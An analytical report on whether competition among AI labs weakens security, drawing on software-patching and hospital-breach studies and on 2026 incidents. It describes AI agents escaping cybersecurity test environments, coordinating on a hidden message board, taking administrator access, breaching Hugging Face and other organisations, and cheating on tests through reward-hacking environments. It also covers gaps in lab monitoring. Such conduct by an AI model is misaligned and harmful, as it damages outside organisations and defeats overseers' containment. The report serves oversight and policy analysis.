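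Larger companies also patched faster, by about 2.5 days for every 10% more in sales, so competition from small firms isn't the only cause of fast patches.

A fast patch doesn't show that the product was secure when it went on sale. In the 2003 model by Arora, Caulkins and Telang, a competitor makes the leading firm release earlier, with more bugs, and then invest more in patching. The 52 days are as consistent with that model as with the idea that competition improves security overall.

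The economist Arrah-Marie Jo reached a different result in *The effect of competition intensity on software security* (2017), which studied 586 web browser flaws that research programmes reported to the makers between 2007 and 2016. The makers took 100 days on average to release a patch. Jo compared patch times with the number of browser makers that had more than 0.5% of users, allowing for the severity and type of each flaw, the age of the software, the company and the general trend over time.

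Patches arrived about 5 days sooner when there was one fewer browser maker. Measuring competition with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index instead of a simple count also linked more competition to slower patches. However, the effect depended on a browser's market share. In one of Jo's two statistical methods, a company with less than 40% of the market released patches about 7% sooner after losing a rival, while a company with more released them about 21% later. The other method also suggested that dominance slowed companies down, but the effect was not statistically significant.

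Jo attributes this to how much a company can gain from better security. When many browsers share the market, each can win only a small part of it by being safer than the rest. A dominant company also has little to gain, because many of its users won't leave whatever it does. In Jo's theoretical model, spending per firm is highest when two equal firms share the market. With five equal firms, each spends about 36% less, and a monopolist spends nothing.

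The main weakness is that 441 of the 586 flaws were in Microsoft's Internet Explorer. The study therefore mostly compares Microsoft with itself at different times, and much else about the company and the internet changed during those ten years. It also includes only flaws that the makers eventually fixed. The published version, *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024), covers 2009 to 2018 and reaches the same conclusions.

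Publicity seems to have had a much larger effect than the number of rivals. In Jo's data, patches came about 50 days sooner when the flaw became public on schedule. Part of this difference may arise because quick patches lead to prompt publication, since Google's research programme, one of the three in the study, publishes a flaw once the patch is out. *An Empirical Analysis of Vendor Response to Software Vulnerability Disclosure* estimates that publishing a flaw immediately brings the patch forward by almost 29 days, which is still more than five times the effect of one browser maker leaving the market.

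### Do customers leave after a breach?

Competition can protect customers only if they find out about bad security and can go elsewhere. American hospitals are a good test of this because since 2009 federal law has required them to tell patients about a breach within 60 days. If a breach affects more than 500 people, the hospital must also tell the media and the government, which lists it on a public website sometimes called the Wall of Shame.

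Kwon and Johnson compared changes in patient numbers at 761 hospitals, matching those that had suffered breaches with similar ones that had not. A breach within the past year made no measurable difference, but several breaches over three years reduced both outpatient visits and admissions. The fall was larger when more records had leaked.

Kwon and Johnson then divided the hospitals by market share. They found a significant loss of patients only in the middle group, whose hospitals each had between about 1.4% and 17.6% of the patients in their area. They call these the competitive markets. They found no significant effect at the largest hospitals, which have few comparable rivals, or at the smallest.

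This definition of competition is loose, since a tiny hospital in a crowded city counts as uncompetitive even though its patients could easily go elsewhere. The estimates are also implausibly large. In the competitive group, each additional breach would cut admissions by roughly 60%, and few hospitals would survive two or three such cuts. The study gives some support to the idea that patients avoid hospitals with repeated breaches when they have a choice, but it doesn't reliably show how strong the effect is.

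Surveys that Kwon and Johnson cite show the same gap between what patients intend and what they do. In one, 57% of people said they would want to find another provider if theirs lost their medical records. In another, 71% said they had rarely left a provider after a breach, and many thought breaches were unavoidable or that changing provider was too difficult. So even where competition does punish weak security, the penalty may come years after the decision that caused the breach.

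### Does faster release mean worse security?

Critics of the AI race often worry more about speed than about the number of rivals. Firefox offers an unusually good test of how speed affects security, because its developer, Mozilla, ran fast and slow versions of the browser side by side. Until 2011, a new version could spend a year in early testing and up to another year in a public trial. Mozilla then began releasing a new version every six weeks, partly to keep up with other browsers' features. It also kept a slow version for large organisations that received little except security fixes for about a year at a time.

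*Moving Targets* (Clark, Collis and colleagues, 2014) compared Firefox's fast and slow releases. Each fast release added 290,000 lines of code on average, and about a tenth of the program changed every six weeks. Over the same period, researchers and users found 465 flaws that affected the fast releases and 420 that affected the slow ones. All 420 were also in the fast releases, so about 90% of the fast releases' flaws were in old code that the two versions shared. Only five of the other 45 came from code that was new in the current release at the time.

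Clark and colleagues suggest that attackers need time to learn how unfamiliar code works, and that frequent changes repeatedly force them to start again. This protection may be weaker in 2026, when attackers can use AI models to read new code.

The comparison counts only the flaws that people found. Fewer than half of the flaws introduced in a fast release were found while that release was current, so new code may have held many more undiscovered flaws. The finding also comes from a single program.

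Mozilla also kept its checks when it began releasing faster. Each version still went through six weeks each of development, stabilisation and public testing, with several versions at different stages at once. The Firefox study is therefore evidence that frequent releases are compatible with reasonable security when every version is still fully tested, but it does not show what happens when a company shortens testing to release sooner.

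Adopting new technology quickly may be a separate risk. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024), a paper on breach disclosure laws, cites research linking greater IT innovativeness in firms to a higher risk of data breaches. *Information Technology Innovativeness and Data-Breach Risk* suggests this may happen because new systems give attackers more ways in and leave employees less certain about what to do. Kwon and Johnson found that hospitals running more healthcare software were considerably more likely to suffer a breach, although those with more electronic record systems were less likely to.

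This resembles the claim that exposure at AI labs grows faster than security, which could also be true of a lab with no rivals.

### When competition helps and when it harms

The hospital and patching results can both be true, because competition encourages a company to improve what its customers can compare. Customers can see which company patched a public flaw first, but not how carefully a hospital controls access to its files. A company might therefore spend too little on preventing breaches and still hurry to repair the flaws that everyone knows about. The patching studies wouldn't detect that underspending, because they start timing only when someone reports a flaw.

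The effect of competition on security may also depend on what companies compete on. Browsers are free, so their makers have to attract users with quality, including security. De Cornière and Taylor argue in *A Model of Information Security and Competition* that the effect depends on the business model, and that companies competing on price will always provide too little security. AI labs sell access to their models at published prices but also compete on quality, so they probably fall somewhere between browser makers and companies that compete on price.

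In all these studies, the people at risk were mostly the company's own customers, who could threaten to leave. A company that was slow to fix a flaw could also come under pressure when other companies patched the same flaw, because their patches helped attackers find it. Neither kind of pressure protects people who have no dealings with the company and don't know that its security is poor.

Some security problems at AI labs resemble the cases where competition helped. If users find a way to make a chatbot reveal other people's conversations and post the method online, they can see how long the lab takes to fix the problem. A lab with close rivals will probably act quickly.

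Customer data is more like hospital records, because a business will usually learn that a lab protects its data poorly only after somebody discloses a breach. The business might move to another lab after several public breaches, but one may not be enough. Switching is also harder for a company that has built its products around a particular model.

Customers can see even less of how a lab protects its model weights and test environments, and many of the people a failure could harm are not customers. The evidence from hospitals suggests that competition could draw money away from this kind of security, but that evidence is weak, and labs have their own reason to guard weights that a rival might steal.

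The hospitals and browser makers weren't competing for one enormous prize. Competition might weaken hidden security much more at AI labs if being first is worth as much as Gan's model assumes. But a lab has a few serious rivals, and losing customers' trust at a critical moment could hurt it more than a breach hurts a hospital.

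## What went wrong in the security failures at AI labs?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next few weeks, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed incidents of their own.

All of these failures happened during cybersecurity tests. The tester gives a model a hacking exercise to learn how dangerous it would be if someone misused it, and usually switches off the filters that stop customers from using it to hack. The exercise is safe only if the test environment contains the model or someone is watching closely enough to intervene.

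| Incident | What failed | Who noticed first | How long it took | Is haste documented? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Containment, monitoring and the response to early warnings | Hugging Face | OpenAI linked its agents to the breach about a week later | Yes, in a newspaper's account of staff warnings |
| Anthropic | An outside firm's test environment had an open internet connection | Anthropic, when it reviewed old tests | At least 12 weeks for the earliest case | No |
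| Meta | The same firm's environment had the same fault | Not public | Not public | No |
| AISI | Testers allowed internet access but did not monitor the tests live | AISI's security team | Up to three days | No |

### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had signs of trouble more than six weeks before the breach. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unapproved message board and agents reaching the internet without permission, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

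On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity in its research systems. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found that agents there were also exchanging messages. The staff on call advised that the test run did not need to stop.

The agents' activity continued until it brought down an internal service late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to that service. OpenAI took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It resumed cyber tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they breached Hugging Face.

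Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still did not know which model had powered the attack. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems started the investigation that found the answer. Agents had been attacking those systems too, though OpenAI says this played no part in the Hugging Face breach. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI told the public the next day. Without the attacks on its own systems, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn what its agents had done, although Hugging Face's investigators had also found traces that pointed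 to OpenAI.

OpenAI has admitted that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Responders knew about the agents' message board on 27 June, but when OpenAI dealt with the compromise on 5 and 6 July, the leaders in charge of incident response were not aware of the board or of how much it mattered. This suggests that either nobody passed on what the June responders had learned, or nobody explained why it was important.

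Hurry or unclear responsibility can cause that sort of lapse, and OpenAI's remedy suggests that unclear responsibility was the cause. The company is centralising its incident response because, it says, misbehaving agents don't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. In June, the staff on call seem to have needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm.

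OpenAI was also not using its existing monitoring widely enough. It checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour mainly when its staff used them for coding, and much less in research tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI already understood the incident when it made the estimate. But if the estimate is even roughly right, OpenAI did not need a scientific advance to catch its agents in time.

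Outsiders have checked very little of this. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit groups that study risks from AI, to examine what the agents did. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI limited their review to events between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the compromise and the quality of the company's own investigation. The review period began on the day the tests resumed, so it left out the decision on 27 June to let the run continue and the discovery on 5 July.

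It also left out the attack on OpenAI itself. On 19 July, agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. For most of these events, the public has only OpenAI's account.

### What staff said about the release date

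OpenAI's report describes the company's decisions to let the June run continue and to resume tests on 7 July, but gives no commercial reason for them. The best evidence that the company was in a hurry comes from a New York Times investigation of September 2026, reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Months before the breach, two employees warned top executives by email that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

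This is close to the evidence critics need to show that managers overrule security to meet a release date. It is also relevant to the later failure, because the employees asked for better monitoring and OpenAI now says better monitoring would have caught the agents. Marcus (2026) concluded in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* that the company had simply raced ahead.

The evidence that competition between labs caused the breach is limited. The employees spoke anonymously, and although the newspaper saw their messages, its account doesn't make clear whether it also saw the executives' replies. The reported reason was a release date, which companies without close rivals have too. The agents that did most of the damage also ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so no launch depended on testing it. If the release schedule contributed to the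 breach, the most likely explanation seems to be that OpenAI had neglected monitoring to get other models out on time and still lacked it when it tested the prototype.

OpenAI told the newspaper that it takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, though it recognised "a need to move faster" on security. It also said it had slowed some AI development.

Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security firm Abundant Security, told the Times that OpenAI had "focused more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure". He also blamed the company's extremely fast growth over four years, which would be a separate cause. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, called the problem "in some sense" specific to OpenAI, though he thought the other labs were not much better. If he is right that OpenAI was worse,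 competition cannot be the whole explanation, since Anthropic and Google are in the same race.

### An open connection at Anthropic

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, the models obtained credentials and several hundred rows of a company's data.

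The runs used a test environment belonging to Irregular, a Tel Aviv firm that tests models for several labs. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew about the access. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. In August, Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the setup of the environment.

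Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped its cyber tests the same day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so evidence of it had been in Anthropic's records for about three months. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

No public evidence shows that Anthropic or Irregular skipped a check to save time. The April date also makes it hard to blame a general neglect of security, because Anthropic started a company-wide security effort that month and moved staff to it from other work. It had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. The company later wrote that this effort had missed model evaluations, especially those run by outside firms.

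Anthropic also admitted that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, faster than its systems could vet them. It froze all changes for about a month and flagged problems, including broken tasks and tasks that rewarded cheating, in more than 10% of the environments in use. Even then, some flawed environments stayed in use because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

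Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to its models' behaviour in the July incidents, since a model that learns to cheat in training may become more willing to do harm to finish a task. If so, the company's rapid production of environments contributed to a security failure by affecting the models' behaviour, not by leaving the environment unsealed. Anthropic does not say whether it was working so quickly because of its rivals. It also stopped for a month, before any incident had become public, which a lab that cared only about speed would not have done.

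### Meta, and a shared supplier

Meta confirmed that an outside tester's mistake gave its Muse Spark 1.1 model internet access, and that the model exploited a weakness at another company. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, Meta has not confirmed a press report that the model also altered the other company's internal systems. Nor has it released a full account, so the public can't tell who first noticed the incident or how long that took.

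Irregular ran that test too, and a separate test of OpenAI models that went wrong in a similar way. The firm later traced its customers' disclosures to one fault in a single test scenario, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. The cases at Anthropic and Meta and this separate OpenAI case therefore look more like one mistake that affected three customers than three independent signs of haste.

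Still, three of the best-funded companies in AI relied on Irregular's environment, and apparently none of them made sure it was sealed. Outsourcing may have saved them time, but Anthropic says it uses outside testers because they offer more varied exercises and an independent view of the model. Those are good reasons to hire them, but they don't justify leaving their environments unchecked.

Not every reported incident was clearly a security failure. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, looked up the answers to a test on GitHub, a code-sharing site it was allowed to access so that it could install software. The model cheated, but it did not escape or enter anyone's systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports METR's count of 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of tests, faked results or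 acted against their users' intentions. A faked result may be serious, but it is not necessarily a security failure, so the total is a poor measure of how well labs protect their systems.

### A tester with nothing to sell

AISI's incident is a useful comparison because the institute has no product to release and no share of the AI market to defend. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several companies' models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that in 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm, though it said that several cases came close to causing harm.

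AISI had deliberately given the models internet access to see what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have, so they did not escape. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI responded much faster than OpenAI or Anthropic did. But it had no monitoring designed to follow the test itself, which could have flagged or blocked the behaviour earlier.

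AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with older, weaker models. It admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face breach and two days after Anthropic stopped its own cyber tests.

AISI's failure is evidence that an organisation's precautions can fall behind its models without commercial pressure. But the race may still have contributed indirectly. AISI tests frontier models, so it needs to keep up with the companies that build them, and it might have had longer to rethink its precautions if those companies had been moving more slowly.

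### Leaks and everyday lapses

Most ways to lose a secret don't require an AI agent. In 2026, unauthorized people gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model through a vendor. As in the xAI leak of July 2025, the compromised access belonged to someone outside the lab.

Independent security researchers told the New York Times that they had recently found bugs at OpenAI that let them read employees' internal communications, as well as weaknesses that would have exposed the company's code and ChatGPT users' chat logs. The researchers said OpenAI at first disregarded their reports, while OpenAI said it acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers raised. The dated emails that could show which account is right are not public.

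When an outside researcher reports a bug privately, the company can fix it before customers find out. But private reporting also avoids the publicity that seems to make software makers hurry, and customers who don't know about a bug can't punish the company for waiting.

According to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, outside researchers also discovered that OpenAI agents had been leaving messages on an obscure German wiki since May, about 18,000 in all. OpenAI had not disclosed this. The messages were visible to anyone who visited the site, and some discussed how to cheat on tests.

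These lapses are weak evidence about whether the race crowds out security. Companies in many industries lose data through vendors and ignore bug reports, and no one has measured how often such incidents happen at AI labs, so the labs can't be compared with other firms of similar size and age.

### Old standards or new abilities

The race's share of the blame depends partly on whether ordinary precautions would have prevented the failures. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026), published in Lawfare, argues that cybersecurity standards that are years old would have done so. Thallam blames faulty test environments, not models outsmarting the people in charge of them. He mentions a rumour in Washington that Anthropic's warnings about Mythos were marketing, but argues that whether the model lived up to them doesn't matter for safety. He suggests that Congress could require labs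 to report security failures like these.

The Anthropic case fits his argument well. Everyone believed the environment was sealed, but it was open and nobody had checked. By Anthropic's account, its models broke in with basic techniques and found no complex weaknesses. An inexperienced human hacker with the same connection might have done as much. The Meta case appears similar.

Thallam's diagnosis fits the Hugging Face breach less well. OpenAI's environment had barriers, but the agents got past them through a previously unknown flaw. No standard can require a company to fix a flaw that no one has discovered. OpenAI described the breach as "unprecedented" in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and later called it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

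OpenAI has an interest in this explanation, since an unprecedented attack is easier to forgive than a missed check. But people outside the company also think the abilities were new. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve, partly because of how the models behave. Containment is still necessary, but it is a poor long-term answer to models that keep looking for a way out and get better at it every few months.

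OpenAI's lessons also give Thallam some support. The company wrote that basic principles, such as giving each system only the access it needs and keeping systems separate, "remain as vital as ever". It found that it needed several independent barriers, so that one failure would not expose everything else. Security specialists have long advised this because some flaws are always unknown. The agents' flaw was new, but it did so much damage partly because OpenAI had too little protection behind the first barrier.

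The early warnings further weaken the argument that the agents' abilities were new. OpenAI could fairly say that it had not expected its agents to cooperate in May. But its responders had seen them do it by 27 June, and knew by 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service, so these abilities should not have surprised the company when it resumed testing. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting. In ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot for us and the world", but its own systems had been showing warning signs for weeks.

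Old standards would probably have prevented the failures at Irregular. At OpenAI, they would have limited the damage, and might have stopped the breach if the company had treated the compromise on 5 July as an intrusion still under way. The researchers' worry that these standards will not contain the next generation of models seems justified.

Each diagnosis suggests a different role for speed. If easy, familiar checks would have been enough, a lab gained almost nothing by skipping them. Overstretched managers would then be a more likely explanation than the race itself, though a race can make that problem worse. If the models' abilities were new, even a careful lab could have failed, and the problem would be that models are improving faster than the defences around them. A lab that took every standard precaution would then still be in danger, and so would the organisations its agents might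 attack.

### How much speed explains

The incidents involved different kinds of speed. OpenAI is the only lab where anyone has documented pressure from a release date, which plausibly contributed to the lack of monitoring. Anthropic was documented making training environments faster than it could check them. At AISI, the models improved faster than staff updated the precautions. A critic who blames "speed" for the failures could mean any of these, but only the pressure at OpenAI resembles a manager giving up security for a launch.

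The models' rapid improvement may be a result of competition, as it is in Gan's model. If so, the race may have contributed to all of the incidents, including AISI's, by leaving everyone less time to adapt. The case reports can't confirm this because they describe only what happened inside each organisation, and nobody knows how quickly a less competitive industry would have reached models like these.

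The public record is also skewed towards organisations that looked for problems and published what they found. Anthropic found its incidents only because a rival's announcement made it search, and a lab that never searched would have no incidents on record. Counting incidents therefore tends to make open organisations look worse than secretive ones. OpenAI reported its breach to European regulators as well as to the public, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that US state laws may be poorly suited to such events.

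A better test of whether haste contributed would compare decisions within one lab. If OpenAI's responders were more willing to let a suspicious test run in the weeks before a launch than at quieter times, that would be strong evidence that the schedule mattered. If they were equally willing all year, poor procedures would be the better explanation. It would help to know what on-call staff wrote on 27 June, who approved the return to testing on 7 July, and whether anyone mentioned a deadline or a competitor on either occasion. Some of those records may become public, because Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the breach and other states have asked the company to preserve its internal documents.

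## Do labs give up security to keep pace?

Frontier developers rarely disclose what they spend on security, so outsiders can't check directly whether labs cut that spending to keep up with rivals. The labs have said more about their staff and schedules, and that evidence is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI have both stopped valuable work to improve security, but mostly soon after something went wrong.

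### Money and computing power

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) is one of the few sources on a lab's budget. Companies file this document with American regulators before they sell shares to the public, and Anthropic filed its own on 26 October. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company's three main costs are serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Any spending on security is included in these costs and not listed separately.

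| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Computing for training, research and internal use (estimated minimum) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Anthropic has plenty of cash but is short of computing power, because customers want more than it can supply. At the end of June it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the commentator thezvi. Anthropic treats its computing power as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how much each use gets. The software that watches AI agents is often an AI model too, so it competes with training and paying customers for the same machines. If the race crowds out security at Anthropic, the company is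 more likely to be saving computing power and engineers' time than dollars, but its filing doesn't give figures for how much of either goes to security.

The filing is more open about risks, listing 88 of them over 93 pages (Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*). Anthropic warns that foreign states, other hackers or insiders could get into its systems, and that a spy could take a job there under a false identity (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Safeguards could be out of date, or someone could switch them off by accident (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). The company also warns that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*).

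That last warning is about what could happen. It resembles the critics' claim that exposure is outgrowing security, but Anthropic was not admitting that this had already happened. Companies routinely list what might go wrong before they sell shares, partly so that investors can't later complain that they weren't warned.

The filing is more useful on competition. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic's central plan is to have its models improve their successors, and it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow the pace of development unless the whole industry does. This is good evidence that Anthropic believes it is in a race, but it doesn't show that the race has taken anything away from its security teams.

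### The letter from the labs' staff

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had breached Hugging Face, employees of the leading labs published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking for the option to buy time. They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration that would come from AI systems doing AI research. thezvi reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

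The letter calls on the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, but doesn't call on any company to slow down now (Fortune, 2026). Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that such agreement among bitter rivals was striking.

The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

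In effect, the signatories are describing the two labs in the earlier worked example, neither of which could be careful alone without falling behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) made the same comparison. The signatories' account is the best testimony available for the claim that labs spend less on security than they would without rivals, because it comes from people who work under competitive pressure. But their testimony is about speed, and a lab could keep racing and still hire more security staff.

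Other insiders were blunter. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models at top speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes both men. Both worried mainly about losing control of future AI systems, and neither said that his company had refused to pay for a particular protection. Pachocki's remark about monitoring comes closest to digital security, since weak monitoring was one of the main faults at OpenAI that summer.

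*How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times, describes how closely OpenAI and Anthropic watch each other. OpenAI set its newest internal model to work on a famous unsolved mathematics problem after seeing rumours that Anthropic had already solved it. In June, the two companies announced within about ten days of each other that they had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. The mathematics example shows that a rival's progress can quickly redirect a lab's researchers, but the article doesn't describe anyone taking people or money away from security to do it.

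### Whether the calls for restraint are sincere

Some observers doubt the motives behind calls for a slowdown, because the leading labs would keep their lead if every lab had to slow down. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's proposal for a way to pause AI development as part of a safety narrative that strengthens the company's market position. Sceptics quoted by the Wall Street Journal say that OpenAI and Anthropic face rising computing costs and have financial reasons to delay their share sales. President Trump also hinted at hidden motives.

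Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, made the more concrete complaint that OpenAI's leaders were asking for a way to slow the industry while the company worked to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Such audits would have bound its rivals too, so OpenAI can't object that it would be acting alone. The company says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents.

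The letter is somewhat less open to this suspicion than the executives' statements. Nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories withheld their names, which would be odd if the letter were only corporate publicity. But Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, so the staff were not speaking entirely independently of their employers.

A selfish motive also doesn't make the complaint false, since a common rule can both raise the labs' profits and cut the risk, as it does in Gan's model. A lab's behaviour when it has to bear the cost alone is more informative. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on risks from AI, notes that the companies have offered to pause only if others do the same.

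### Is security falling behind?

Anthropic has supplied the clearest evidence that a lab's exposure to attack can outgrow its security. In April 2026, it decided that its defences were falling behind, and it later gave three reasons. Its Mythos model had become valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its staff were using so many AI agents that the old ways of controlling access no longer worked, and it was building infrastructure faster than a security team of fixed size could protect it. All three are effects of rapid growth, which a company without rivals might also experience.

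The response was large. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, so the engineers alone were probably around 3% of the company or somewhat more.

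The work was mostly basic. Anthropic cut the number of people and programs with permanent access to model weights or customer data, blocked unapproved data transfers out of its computing clusters, and made internal services verify each other's identity. It is somewhat worrying that one of the most valuable companies in AI still had so many well-known precautions to take in 2026. The changes are also evidence against the idea that labs leave their controls unchanged while their models improve.

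Anthropic had also improved its checks on training environments with each generation of models, from a handful of automated detectors to a review of every environment, but by spring 2026 the checks could no longer keep up. The company also discovered that configuration errors had caused some training runs to reward or penalise the model's written reasoning. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its thinking, which would make it harder to monitor. During the month-long freeze, the company rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass review again before use.

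Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test records, after the tests had ended. Within about a month of disclosing its incidents, it had a detector running that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. If the company could build that in a month, it could presumably have built it earlier, and the most likely reason it didn't is that nobody had made it a priority.

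*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the labs' security at roughly RAND's third level, which should stop criminal groups and insiders but not the leading state hackers. This is one outside specialist's overall judgement, and no auditor has confirmed it. The essay notes that Anthropic has adopted or begun to approach some measures from the fourth level, such as letting certain computers run only approved programs. It also cites a British government estimate that AI abilities are now doubling at least every four months, compared with every eight months previously. Security is improving too, but nobody has measured how fast, so the two rates can't yet be compared.

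The essay's main concern is models that the public never sees, such as versions with their safeguards removed for testing and versions trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them. These might be more useful to a thief than the released model, yet a lab may never assess some of them because it doesn't plan to sell them.

Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI has warned about missing safeguards on internal models. According to Gioino, he told reporters that missing safeguards were potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents, but didn't say which. Labs have a good reason to remove safeguards for a hacking test but less excuse in everyday use. Anthropic is now building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which suggests that employees could do so before.

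### Less time for outside testers

Labs also invite outside organisations to test their models before release. Some of these testers say they now get days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Several testers often have to share one connection with a usage limit, so they run out of capacity before finishing a thorough test. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, blames their dependence on the companies. The labs give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

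Some testers also face rising costs. Chris Canal, who runs a testing company called EquiStamp, was asked to build a harder hacking test, which would require unpublished software flaws. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A frontier developer dismissed the problem and told him that its model could simply look for new flaws on the open internet. That suggestion is alarming because the AI agents in that summer's incidents did their damage on the open internet.

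Short deadlines before a release are what we would expect if labs were hurrying to beat each other. But the testers mostly measure how dangerous a model is, not how well the lab guards it. Their tests affect digital security indirectly, because a lab that underestimates a model's hacking ability may put it in a test environment too weak to hold it. Testing just before release also comes too late to prevent this. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, points out that a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests.

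### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The most systematic comparison of the labs is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, from public documents and a 35-question survey that five companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas using 37 indicators, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score out of 4.3.

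| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C or C+ | C+ | C+ |
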